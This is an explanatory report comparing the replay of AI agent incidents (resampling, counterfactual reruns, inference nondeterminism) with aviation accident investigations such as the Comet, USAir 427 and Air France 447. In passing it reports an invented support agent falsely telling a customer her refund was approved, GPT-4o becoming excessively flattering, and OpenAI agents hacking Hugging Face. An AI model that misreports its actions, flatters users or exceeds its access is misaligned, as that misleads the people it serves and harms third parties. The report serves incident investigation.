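# How replaying AI incidents compares with physical accident investigation

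## What does it mean to replay an AI incident?

Replaying an AI incident means running an AI system again from the records of an occasion when it failed, to find out why. Engineers can attempt this because an AI model is a set of files, and the messages it received and the text it produced are often saved as files too. Physical accident investigators cannot fly a crashed aircraft again, so they work backwards from wreckage, flight recorders, tests and interviews. Whether the surviving files give AI investigators an advantage is an open question, partly because people use "replay" for at least four different activities.

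An incident here is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or came close to it. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares several definitions, which differ on whether near misses count. One from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, requires actual harm or an infringement of rights, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also counts "near harm".

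The following invented case is adapted from *The Postmortem With No Root Cause*, an essay on incident reviews. A customer asks an online shop's support assistant whether she will get a refund for a broken kettle. The assistant looks up her order and runs a check, which returns "eligible". A second check, on whether anyone has authorised the payment, has not returned a result yet. The assistant tells her that the shop has approved her refund, although nobody has. A week later, she complains.

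The assistant's text is written by a language model. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. A snapshot is a fixed, named version of those weights. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness, in a step called sampling. The context is everything available to the model at that moment, which here includes the customer's message, the shop's hidden instructions, the order record and the result of the check. The assistant is an agent because it acts in steps through tools, looking things up and possibly issuing refunds. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles the context, runs the tools and returns the results. Many models also write out some reasoning,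 called a chain of thought, before they answer. The log is the stored record of the run, including its inputs, outputs, tool calls, times and settings.

### Four activities under one name

The simplest way to use the log is to read it. Log review requires only that the log survives, and it shows what happened. In the refund case, a reader would see the order record, the word "eligible", the premature reply and the late authorisation check. This may well be enough to suggest a fix, but it doesn't show which of those things mattered. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone reading a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They cite a study that identified 14 types of failure in 150 agent runs and found that one of them, faulty verification, was also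 frequent in successful runs. Noticing that the refund agent skipped a check therefore doesn't establish that the skip caused the failure, because the agent may skip the same check every day without harm.

Exact replay is much more demanding. It means running the same model on the same inputs and settings to get the same output, token for token, and it tests whether the event can be repeated at all. The investigator needs the original model snapshot, the full context and the sampling settings. In practice, the investigator may also need the same serving stack, the hardware and software on which the provider runs the model, since outputs can vary even when the settings do not. For an agent, the environment it acted on must also be restored to its earlier state, including the shop's order database, which has changed since the kettle incident.

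Restoring the environment is hard even with no language model involved. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated environment at 24 points, restored several copies of each, and let a fixed program continue. Copies from the same point always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when simulated tools failed occasionally, and at 20 of the 24 when the tools failed more often. The saved state had left out the program's position in its stream of random numbers, and restoring that position made every copy match the original run. Agreement among reruns is therefore poor evidence that any of them resembles the original event.

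Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found much the same with real logs. They took 71 failed agent runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, mail and music apps, and executed the recorded actions again without calling the model. Under the declared settings, 42 runs matched. Most of the 29 mismatches were fairly harmless, since in 24 of them only printed text differed and the final database and test verdict were the same. When they reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 runs matched. But two runs could produce matching output and still differ. In one case, two reconstructions agreed on everything the researchers had checked, and then an identical password-reset request, with an identical response, left different entries in the two databases.

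In resampling, the investigator runs the model many times from the same logged point and counts how often the failure recurs, without trying to repeat the original event exactly. This requires the original weights and context but not the original random numbers. In *The Postmortem With No Root Cause*, engineers rerun the refund conversation and the agent gets it right nine times out of ten, so they have no root cause to record. The essay recommends treating the failure as a rate. A colleague can verify a report that the chance of a false approval on ambiguous cases fell from an estimated 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent (the figures are illustrative).

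Checking whether a model still fails takes more runs than people tend to expect. If it fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent reruns is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 4 per cent, ten reruns will show no failure about two times in three, and it takes 74 reruns to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. At 0.3 per cent, it takes about 1,000. An engineer who closes a ticket after ten correct reruns of a refund conversation therefore has little evidence that the problem is gone.

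The chain of thought should be handled the same way. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) treats the reasoning up to any given sentence as defining a range of possible continuations, so a single transcript is one sample from that range.

Dreadnode's *Resampling & Replay*, the documentation for a tool called AgentLens, describes two ways to resample. The first, which takes fewer resources, sends one recorded request to the model again and collects the answers, without running tools or changing files. The second restores the agent's files to an earlier step and lets the agent continue with working tools. Dreadnode calls this second method "replay", but this report counts it as resampling because the agent writes a new response and may act differently. It cannot undo effects outside the agent's working directory, such as network requests. If used carelessly on the refund agent,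 it could send the customer another email.

In a counterfactual rerun, an investigator changes one thing and then resamples to find out what made the difference. In the refund case, the failure may have come from the ambiguous order record, from hidden instructions that never said the agent lacks authority to approve refunds, or from the eligibility result arriving before the authorisation result. The investigator can change one of these, keep the others fixed, and see whether the failure rate changes. Everything needed for resampling must survive in a form that the investigator can edit. Anthropic judges explanations of model behaviour in a closely related way, by whether they help predict what the model will do on altered inputs. For example, if misleading parameter names caused a coding error by Gemma, a Google model, then renaming the parameters should prevent it.

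The comparison needs a control, because an agent that is run again may succeed even if nothing is changed. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) included such a control in a simulated retailer's back office, where agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. They restored the state just before a chosen step, substituted a different action and let the agent continue five times. As a placebo, they also ran five continuations that repeated the agent's original action. The difference in success rates is the effect of the change. They kept 62 failures in which the agents rarely succeeded by chance (3.5 per cent of the time, on average). Of the 13 models tested at proposing a single corrective action, the best raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo.

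That is a strong result for replay under favourable conditions. The environment was deterministic, and before changing anything, the software checked that every recorded observation was reproduced byte for byte. A real shop's systems may not reproduce observations exactly. Canale and Soulis also point out that an effective repair need not address the earliest cause. For example, sending every refund request to a human would stop false approvals but reveal almost nothing about why the agent made one.

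### Trigger and disposition

Suppose a counterfactual rerun shows that the model failed because the order record was ambiguous. The investigator has found the trigger, the feature of this run that set off the failure, but not why this model responds to an ambiguous record by giving the customer good news. Perhaps its training rewarded answers that customers liked. That training would have given the model a disposition, a standing tendency to fail in a certain way that is present in every conversation.

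*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) makes a similar distinction between system factors, which predispose an agent to incidents, and contextual factors, which precipitate them. In one of its examples, another customer-support agent normally bases its advice on the customer's order history, but gives generic advice when a limit on the number of lookups blocks the history. The blocked lookup is the trigger in this case. The paper's system factors are a wider category than disposition, since they include hidden instructions and the harness as well as training, and the paper says that the distinction between system and contextual factors is not always clear.

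The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Tidying the shop's order records is enough if the trouble was peculiar to those records, but if the model is generally inclined to announce approvals, another muddled document will lead it to do so again. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post in favour of "model forensics", lists whether a behaviour is "a robust disposition or a fragile artifact of the specific setting" among the questions an investigation should settle.

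Reruns are better suited to finding what triggers a behaviour than to finding its origin. By varying the context widely enough while keeping the weights fixed, an investigator can map how far a disposition extends. But the disposition originates in training, which a rerun of the finished model does not examine. Ezell and colleagues recall that GPT-4o became excessively flattering after OpenAI updated it in April 2025. Although OpenAI had built the model and made the changes itself, it could only hypothesise that several adjustments, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called for independent investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wanted to know what the agents did and under what conditions and, as a separate question, whether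 particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour.

### The claim and the case against it

Supporters of replay would argue that AI incidents are easier to investigate because software can be copied and rerun at will. An air accident investigator gets one wreck, whereas an AI investigator can restore the model exactly as it was after each experiment and try something else, with no interference between trials and using only some computing time. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* adds that investigators can read the model's written reasoning, resample the parts of the context that look important and run clean counterfactuals. Computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, writing in Gizmodo, describe a system called AI Psychiatry that recovers a failed model and "reanimates" it for systematic testing. On this view, AI failures should be easier to explain than crashes.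 Assurances of safety might improve too, since engineers could test a fix hundreds of times on the case that went wrong, while older branches of engineering have often had to generalise from a few unrepeatable accidents.

Sceptics reply that a log holds only what the harness's designers chose to keep. The provider may have withdrawn the model, and a rerun with what remains may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the incident. Sympathetic researchers concede much of this. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that the ability to reproduce incidents is "far from given". At a minimum, someone must have kept the message history and snapshots of the file system, and an agent that dealt with live outside services may still be impossible to rerun faithfully. The post suggests that language models could simulate the missing tool results, but these would be guesses at what the tools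 actually returned. The Georgia Tech team notes that outside investigators have no guaranteed access to a proprietary system's internal data.

Some of the scepticism would remain even with perfect records. An investigator who keeps asking why the agent approved the refund eventually reaches "because it sampled those tokens", which *The Postmortem With No Root Cause* considers true but useless. The investigator can know the exact failure rate and still not know why the failures happen. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on investigating suspicious conduct by AI models, starts from the point that behaviour alone does not establish why a model acted as it did, since an alarming action can come from confusion. A sceptic might add that crash investigators examine the aircraft that crashed, whereas a rerun is a new event whose resemblance to the original has to be measured.

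The usual standard of comparison is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates aviation accidents. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes how its investigators travel to the site, have full access to flight logs and maintenance records, and can interview the relevant staff. The board cannot regulate, and the Federal Aviation Administration makes new safety rules. The board's formal finding, called the probable cause, states what most likely caused the accident. Investigators infer it from physical evidence, records and testimony, without repeating the flight. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) credits the NTSB's databases with a detailed public record built on extensive specialist investigation, and observes that AI incident databases have no comparable investigative system behind them.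 *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent". Any comparison between the two fields is therefore uneven. Some of what the NTSB achieves comes from its methods of inference, but some comes from its staff, its legal powers and its right to see the records, and an AI investigator does not gain these by being able to rerun a model.

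## How do accident investigators find a cause without rerunning the accident?

Accident investigators work largely by elimination. They list what could have brought an aircraft down, work out what traces each would have left, and compare those with the wreckage, the recordings and the testimony. They can also rerun parts of the accident. They can put the aircraft's surviving components on a test bench, load a similar aircraft until it breaks, and try to reproduce the flight path in a simulator.

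### From the crash site to the report

The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* divides an investigation into five stages: the decision to investigate, fact-gathering, analysis leading to a probable cause, adoption of a final report, and a campaign to get safety recommendations accepted. The stages overlap. For example, investigators analysing an engine's performance may find they need more data from its manufacturer.

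An investigator from the nearest regional office usually reaches the site first and secures it until the "Go Team", a group of specialists on call, takes over. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* (2002), a major crash may involve more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen "parties", which are organisations such as the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union that lend technical staff. The manual warns that the first accounts of an accident are often incomplete and wrong.

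The specialists then divide the work, according to the NTSB's description of its Go Team. The structures group documents the wreckage, which the operator must preserve, and calculates the angle of impact to infer the aircraft's course and attitude just before it hit. Other groups examine the engines, the hydraulic and electrical systems, the weather and the radar record. The operations group reconstructs the flight and the crew's duties over the preceding days, while human performance specialists look at fatigue, medication, training, workload and equipment design.

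The recorders go to headquarters in Washington. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and heading. The cockpit voice recorder keeps the most recent stretch of cockpit sound, overwriting what came before. Investigators analyse other sounds as well as speech. In the Boeing 737 case described below, these included thumps, engine noise and the pilots' breathing.

Each group keeps one set of field notes, which every member must sign or attach a written disagreement to. This matters when the manufacturer's engineers and the pilots' union are in the same group. Under 10 per cent of the work is done at the scene, according to AIN's *A glimpse at how NTSB conducts investigations* (2007), an article in the aviation trade press. After leaving the site, investigators hold follow-up interviews, review maintenance and company records, take engines and instruments apart,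 and run flight tests and simulations.

The NTSB keeps facts and analysis apart. Its preliminary report, issued after roughly a month, contains only facts and no probable cause. The parties check the later factual reports for accuracy but, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*, take no part in the analysis. They may submit their own proposed findings, which the board publishes. The board's members then decide on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations at a public meeting.

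### The Comet: a cabin in a water tank

On 10 January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first type of jet airliner to enter scheduled passenger service, broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. It had no flight recorder. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), a committee chaired by an official of the airline, BOAC, listed possible causes, including vibrating control surfaces, gusts, metal fatigue in the wing and an engine fire. Engineers modified the fleet to guard against every cause they could think of, and the Comets returned to service on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet crashed near Naples, at about the same height and after about the same time in the air.

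The committee had thought fire the most likely cause. It had largely discounted fatigue in the pressurised cabin, because de Havilland had pressurised a test section of the cabin about 18,000 times before it cracked at the corner of a window. At the time of those tests, no Comet in service had made more than about 800 pressurised flights. But the test section did not represent a real aircraft well, because de Havilland had earlier loaded it some 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure. Engineers now generally think that these overloads strengthened the metal around the windows.

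After the Naples crash, the government gave the problem to the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE) at Farnborough. Its engineers turned to cabin fatigue mainly because the two accidents looked so alike, and because the modifications seemed to have dealt with many of the other possible causes. They immersed the cabin of another Comet in a tank, filled both with water, and repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of a flight. They also bent the wings to imitate gusts. They used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500 lb bomb and almost certainly destroyed the evidence of where the failure began. The aircraft had made 1,230 pressurised flights in service. After the equivalent of 1,830 more, or 3,060 in all, the cabin failed at the corner of a window.

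The test showed that a Comet's cabin could fail from fatigue far sooner than its designers had believed, but not that the Elba aircraft had failed this way. The Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 pressurised flights, and the Naples aircraft only 900. The RAE replied that structures built to the same drawings vary a great deal. Under high stress, the strongest may last at least nine times as long as the weakest, and the lives of these three aircraft differed by a factor of just over three. The tank also left out engine vibration and some other sources of fatigue, so 3,060 flights in the test might have equalled about 2,500 real ones. The chief technical officer of the Air Registration Board, which set the airworthiness requirements, still thought it improbable that two aircraft would fail at about a third of the life of the one in the tank, but he could not suggest another cause.

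The wreckage closed most of this gap. By the end of August 1954, searchers had raised about 70 per cent of the Elba aircraft by weight. The engineers made wooden models that would break where they suspected the cabin had failed, launched them from a balloon and photographed the falling pieces. The pieces came down much as the damage to the real aircraft suggested. The engineers reasoned that the burst must have thrown some large pieces clear, so they extended the search back along the flight path. An Italian fishing boat brought up part of the cabin roof containing two small windows. The first fracture had run through the corners of those windows, and experts found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole beside one of them. Marks left on the wing by pieces of the cabin showed that the cabin had burst while the aircraft was flying more or less normally.

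All four engines had very similar damage to their turbine shafts, and the engine makers suspected that the wing had pitched violently nose-down while the engines were still running. To test this, they hung a running engine from a pivot and let it swing. When it was swinging at nearly 180 degrees a second, part of the turbine assembly broke just as it had in the wreck. The break-up had therefore damaged the engines, so the engineers could rule out the engine damage as a cause.

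The court also considered a rival theory from a propeller specialist, who argued that the glue holding the cabin's skin to its stiffeners had failed because the skin cooled much faster than the stiffeners as the aircraft climbed. He assumed a temperature difference of as much as 60 or 70°C, but engineers found in flight tests on another Comet that the probable maximum was about 10°C. He objected that measurements in steady flight might not represent a climb, and the court agreed that this objection had some force. It rejected the theory mainly because the same glue had an excellent record in other aircraft and because investigators found no weakness in it when they examined the wreckage.

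For the Naples crash, the court had the same tank test and the same theory but no wreckage, since salvage was impossible. Hansard (1955) records the minister telling Parliament that the court could give no positive answer and had concluded only that it was "at least possible" that the cause was the same. So the rerun showed what could happen to a Comet, but the court gave a definite cause only where it also had wreckage to examine.

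### The 737 rudder: a valve that left no marks

Investigators took four and a half years to find a cause for the crash of USAir flight 427, even though they had its recorders and wreckage. The Boeing 737 was approaching Pittsburgh on 8 September 1994 when it met the turbulent wake of an airliner ahead, rolled to the left and dived into the ground, killing all 132 people aboard. According to the NTSB, its flight data recorder stored only 11 kinds of measurement, which did not include the rudder's position.

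The NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427, Boeing 737-300, N513AU* (1999) describes how the board ruled out possible causes. Explosives experts examined the wreckage, and investigators compared the recordings with those from Pan Am flight 103, which a bomb had destroyed over Lockerbie. They found no sign of a bomb or an in-flight fire. The aircraft had not broken up in the air, because all its control surfaces lay at the main wreckage site and all but one of more than 100 witnesses described it as intact. Radar data and the recordings helped rule out a collision, and the weather was clear.

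That left the rudder, which the investigators calculated had swung fully to the left. Either a pilot had pushed the left pedal and held it down, or the hydraulic unit that moves the rudder had malfunctioned. The unit's control valve had survived the crash. It contains two slides, one inside the other, with clearances of less than two ten-thousandths of an inch. The investigators measured these clearances and inspected the surfaces at up to 130 times magnification. The unit passed the manufacturer's acceptance test several times and behaved normally under twice the load that the wake might have exerted. In separate tests, the investigators let fine particles build up in a unit and put chips of rubber, metal and other materials into a valve. Only a hardened-steel chip withstood the greatest force they applied. Parker Hannifin, which made the unit, concluded that there was no evidence of a malfunction.

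For the first time in any of its investigations, the board then set up an independent panel to criticise its work and propose more tests. With the panel's help, investigators found a previously unknown failure in which temperature differences could jam the outer slide against the valve's housing. When a pilot then pressed a pedal, the inner slide could travel too far and send hydraulic fluid the wrong way, moving the rudder in the opposite direction to the one the pilot wanted. According to a copy of the board's summary in accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries*, this jam might leave no obvious physical evidence. A valve with no signs of jamming was therefore no longer strong evidence against the theory, but investigators also could not expect to confirm the theory by inspecting the valve.

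The investigators instead compared the crash with two other events. United Airlines flight 585, also a 737, had crashed at Colorado Springs in March 1991, and the NTSB had closed its first investigation the following year without determining a cause. Fire and the attempts to remove the rudder unit had damaged its valve too badly for testing. In 1996 the pilots of Eastwind Airlines flight 517 briefly lost control of a 737 near Richmond, Virginia, and landed safely. This time the investigators could interview the crew, measure an undamaged valve and test-fly the intact aircraft.

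The board built computer simulations of all three events and found it could match the recorded flight paths by assuming a jammed outer slide. The pilots' union pointed out that the rudder would have had to move at the same rate in each case, and thought it extremely unlikely that three pilots on different days had all pressed the pedal at that rate. USAir argued that its crew would not have held full left rudder for 23 seconds while using the other controls to oppose it. The investigators also had specialists from Russia, the US Navy and NASA assess the pilots' speech and breathing for clues to what the pilots were doing.

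A matching simulation may not identify the cause, however. In Boeing's account of the Eastwind event, a fault in an automatic rudder-damping system had cleared itself. The pilots' union favoured the board's account, but acknowledged that both accounts fitted the same recorded data and that changing the assumptions could make different scenarios match. The union preferred the jam explanation because of the rate of rudder movement, which Boeing did not accept as evidence of a common malfunction.

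Boeing thought it plausible that startled pilots had pushed the wrong pedal on flight 427. In a submission excerpted in AVweb's *USAir 427*, it also argued that a theory needs "conclusive" and "decisive" evidence before it can become a probable cause. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) likewise saw too little evidence to establish a rudder failure. In March 1999 the board nevertheless found that the rudder had "most likely" moved opposite to the pilots' command, and that the same had most likely happened on the other two aircraft. By then Boeing had redesigned the valve and begun fitting the new version throughout the 737 fleet. Its engineers could see that the old valve could fail dangerously without agreeing that it had caused the crash.

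### Air France 447: before and after the recorders

A better recorder would have settled much of the argument about the 737. Air France flight 447 allows a more direct comparison, because investigators first worked without the recorders and then obtained them. The Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people aboard.

At first the French investigation bureau, the BEA, had floating debris, bodies and a series of automatic maintenance messages that the aircraft had sent by satellite in its last minutes. The messages showed that its airspeed readings had become inconsistent. The investigators inferred from the way the debris had crumpled that the aircraft had hit the water intact, more or less level and falling fast. But they could not connect the two findings. Other crews had temporarily lost their airspeed readings in similar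 aircraft and flown on safely, so the faulty readings alone could not explain the crash. At the end of 2009 the BEA said it had still not determined the causes.

In April 2011 a search team found the wreckage on the seabed, at a depth of about 3,900 metres, and the recorders came up the following month. They still worked after almost two years under water, so the investigators could follow the flight second by second. Ice crystals had most likely blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall.

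The recorders could not establish why the pilots had acted this way, so the BEA asked human factors specialists to consider what the crew could see, hear and feel, how airlines had trained them, and how they had shared their tasks. An investigator who has used an AI agent's log to find exactly when the agent went wrong is in a similar position, and still has to find out why. Even so, the recordings were much better than the earlier evidence. In 2009 the BEA did not know that a pilot's inputs had caused the aircraft to stall, and testing the probes could not have revealed it.

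### What a partial rerun can establish

These tests roughly correspond to the AI activities described earlier. The water-tank test resembles resampling, but with a sample of one and a different aircraft from the one that crashed. The swinging-engine test is closer to a counterfactual rerun, since the engineers varied the rotation speed and watched for the damage to appear. The 737 investigators had the actual valve, a considerable advantage, but they had to replace an actuator rod and linkage that the impact had damaged. They also doubted that the hydraulic fluid they recovered was representative, because it came from broken components.

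A physical test includes only the conditions that its designers thought of. The 737 valve passed years of tests before anyone tested one with the right combination of heat and jamming. De Havilland's 18,000 pressurisations gave false reassurance because nobody realised how the earlier overloads had changed the specimen. Investigators reduce this risk by checking each test against independent evidence, such as the fracture in the Elba aircraft's roof.

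Comparing accidents also helps investigators decide what to test. The resemblance between the Elba and Naples crashes justified an expensive experiment on cabin fatigue. After the Eastwind event, investigators had an intact aircraft of the same type as two that had been destroyed. A fleet built to the same drawings gives investigators more than one chance to observe the same weakness, as copies of an AI model would, although real aircraft differ from one another in ways that copied files do not.

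### One cause or several

US regulations direct the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to establish the facts and circumstances of an accident. The NTSB uses these to determine "one or more probable causes", in the words of the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process*. It does not assign blame or liability. Investigators generally prefer to name several contributing factors, because most accidents would not have happened if any one of several things had been different.

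The board's probable cause for flight 427 mentions only the rudder and its valve, but the parties' submissions list more factors. USAir wanted the board to add, as a contributing cause, Boeing's failure to tell airlines that, below a certain speed, a 737's other controls could not overcome a fully deflected rudder. Boeing said that the training airlines commonly gave at the time had not prepared pilots for such a violent upset. The FAA's *Boeing Model 737-3B7* notes that the crew's full nose-up command stalled the aircraft and compounded the loss of control. If the aircraft had been flying faster, or if the crew had known how to respond, the jammed valve might have caused a frightening incident but no deaths.

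Each of these factors suggests a different remedy. Besides the new valve, the board sought better training in recovering from unusual attitudes, more measurements on flight recorders, and a rudder system with a reliable backup. If the board had stopped investigating at the valve, it could have justified only the new valve, and it warned that 737s with the redesigned valve could still have other, possibly catastrophic, rudder failures.

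The BEA's final report on Air France 447, published in 2012, likewise describes a succession of events and then the factors that made them likely. Frozen probes alone would not explain why other crews had survived the same fault. If the report had named only the pilots, nobody would have a reason to replace the probes or ask why trained pilots had failed to recognise a stall.

A chain of causes has no obvious end, and where investigators stop depends largely on what someone can change. The term "root-cause analysis" can therefore be misleading, because it suggests a single origin. The Comet's cabin burst because a crack had grown. The crack grew because stress around the windows was too high, and the design passed because de Havilland and the regulators believed that a cabin that survived twice its working pressure would not fail from fatigue in service. One could go on to ask why they believed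 this.

The Comet court traced the cause to the aircraft's design and went no further. It thought the crack had probably begun at the bolt hole but could not rule out a small manufacturing crack near the opposite corner of the same window. This made little practical difference, because lowering the stress around the windows would deal with both. The court was unsure of the trigger but confident of the disposition, in the terms used earlier. When counsel for the government asked how far several factors had contributed, the court answered that the question did not arise. Later investigators would probably have said more about the testing and the regulations. The term "root cause" is harmless as a reminder to look beyond the part that broke, but it is harmful when an incident form has only one box for the answer. In the refund case, an ambiguous record, a missing instruction and the model's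 own tendencies could all belong in that box.

### How long it takes, and how often it fails

The NTSB handles about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year and tries to finish each investigation within 12 to 24 months. The investigation of Flight 427 was the board's longest aviation case up to that point. The Comet court reported about 13 months after the Elba crash. The BEA took just over three years to explain Air France 447, nearly two of them without the recorders.

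There is less evidence on how often investigators fail to find a cause. Business Jet Traveler, a trade magazine, reports that the NTSB has failed to determine a probable cause in only a few investigations, but gives no figure. Any figure would depend on how much proof the board required. Flight 427 would have remained unexplained under the standard that Boeing proposed. The board first left United 585 unexplained, then found a cause eight years after the crash, largely from what investigators had learned from other aircraft.

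## Can a logged model run be repeated exactly?

The engineers at Farnborough tested a different Comet from the ones that crashed and could only estimate how alike the aircraft were. Someone investigating an AI incident with the right snapshot has the same model that failed, with identical weights, but running it again on the same context often produces different text. People who run a model on their own hardware can usually remove this variation if they accept slower output, but customers of a hosted model usually cannot. In either case, an agent's run is harder to repeat because its environment has to be reproduced too.

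### Where the variation enters

Each possible next token has a score z, and the software picks it with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the probabilities less even, concentrating them on the highest-scoring tokens. At temperature zero the formula is undefined, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which should leave no randomness.

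At higher temperatures, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 to choose each word. In the refund case, suppose the next word is "approved" with probability 0.62 and "pending" with probability 0.38. The software writes "approved" if the number is below 0.62 and "pending" otherwise. A formula generates the sequence of draws from a starting value, called the seed, so reusing the seed repeats the draws. But the same draws don't guarantee the same text. If the draw is 0.6199 and the probability of "approved" falls from 0.62 to 0.6198, the assistant will write "pending" instead.

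The probabilities can differ between runs, even with the same weights and context, because computers round, and rounding can make a total depend on the order of addition. If a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 1,230, 4 and 4 from left to right, it first gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. It then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports 102 different answers from adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. All were extremely close to the true total, zero.

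A model does a huge number of additions for every token. Most rounding differences in these sums have no visible effect, because the token with the highest score stays ahead. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how a tiny change can reverse the order of two almost tied tokens. The model then continues from a different token, so everything after it may differ as well.

Thinking Machines Lab disputes a common view that the order of the additions changes mainly because GPUs, the chips that run most large models, do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. Its researchers ran the same large matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times and got results identical to the last bit.

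Repeating a request can produce a different output because of other customers' requests, according to *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a remedy. To save time, a provider's server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is large, each of the GPU's cores can work through whole sums on its own. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and combine the results, which can slightly change the total. The server would do exactly the same thing again if it received exactly the same batch, but a log of one customer's conversation would not normally include the other requests.

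Batches can also affect which parts of a model process a token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the experts a token reaches can depend on the other text in the batch, because each expert may have limited capacity. Different weights may then process the same token, which is a larger change than a rounding difference. *AgentReplay* (2026), a tool for comparing serving systems, records which experts the model used so that a replay can use the same ones.

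Hardware can also change the output, because a different type of GPU may do the sums in a different order. Using a new version of the software or spreading the model over more GPUs may have the same effect. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, measured when and how far outputs diverge as these conditions change. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) cites their work as showing that the divergence can be significant even when the software always takes the top token. Yuan and colleagues recommend storing weights in 16 bits, as is usual, but doing all the arithmetic in 32. The extra precision makes two tokens less likely to swap places in the ranking, but cannot rule it out.

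### A thousand answers to one prompt

In a study published in September 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They set the temperature to zero and generated 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each.

The runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. An investigator trying to reproduce any one of these answers with a single rerun under the same conditions would have had less than an 8 per cent chance of succeeding.

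All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City". Those 992 answers had split into dozens of versions by the end. The difference in birthplace is harmless because both statements are true, but an agent choosing between two nearly tied actions might do something quite different on a rerun.

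The researchers then replaced the arithmetic routines with "batch-invariant" ones, which add the numbers for a given request in the same order regardless of how many other requests are in the batch. All 1,000 answers were identical. This supports their explanation, though they report the test for only one prompt and one model.

A separate test measured the slowdown on the much smaller Qwen3-8B. With ordinary software, one GPU took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests of about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 62 per cent longer than the ordinary software. Little effort had gone into making the deterministic versions fast.

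### What software and providers offer

Open-source projects soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for serving models. In its tests, most workloads ran 25 to 45 per cent slower, and the average slowdown was about 34 per cent. *LLM-42* instead generates text in the usual fast way, checks the tokens with a fixed order of additions, and discards and redoes any that might not repeat. Only requests that need to be repeatable require the extra computation.

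vLLM, another widely used serving program, has a deterministic mode that an operator switches on with a single setting. In late 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes it as a beta feature and warns that it may reduce performance. The mode works on several families of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, and the developers have tested it on dozens of models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. It does not require a temperature of zero. One of the examples uses a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed, so the software repeats the random draws as well as the arithmetic.

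An investigator can rely on these modes only if someone switched them on before the incident. If the refund assistant was running on an ordinary server, its reply may have depended on a batch that nobody recorded. The shop could turn on a deterministic mode afterwards and get the same reply on every rerun, but that reply might not be the one the customer received. The hardware has to match too. *DiFR* points out that batch-invariant software gives identical results only while the model, the software and the type of chip stay the same, and that real services often use several types of GPU.

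Customers of hosted models have fewer options. In 2023, OpenAI let developers choose a seed and began returning a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when OpenAI alters its systems in ways that might affect the output. OpenAI's since-archived guide, *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), promises only "(mostly)" consistent results. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, warns that responses may still vary when the seed and fingerprint both match, and that longer responses tend to be less repeatable.

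Open-source software has become more repeatable, but some hosted services are removing these controls. *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, notes that OpenAI has marked the seed setting in one of its main interfaces as deprecated. According to OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many providers' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports a temperature setting and ignores any value a developer supplies.

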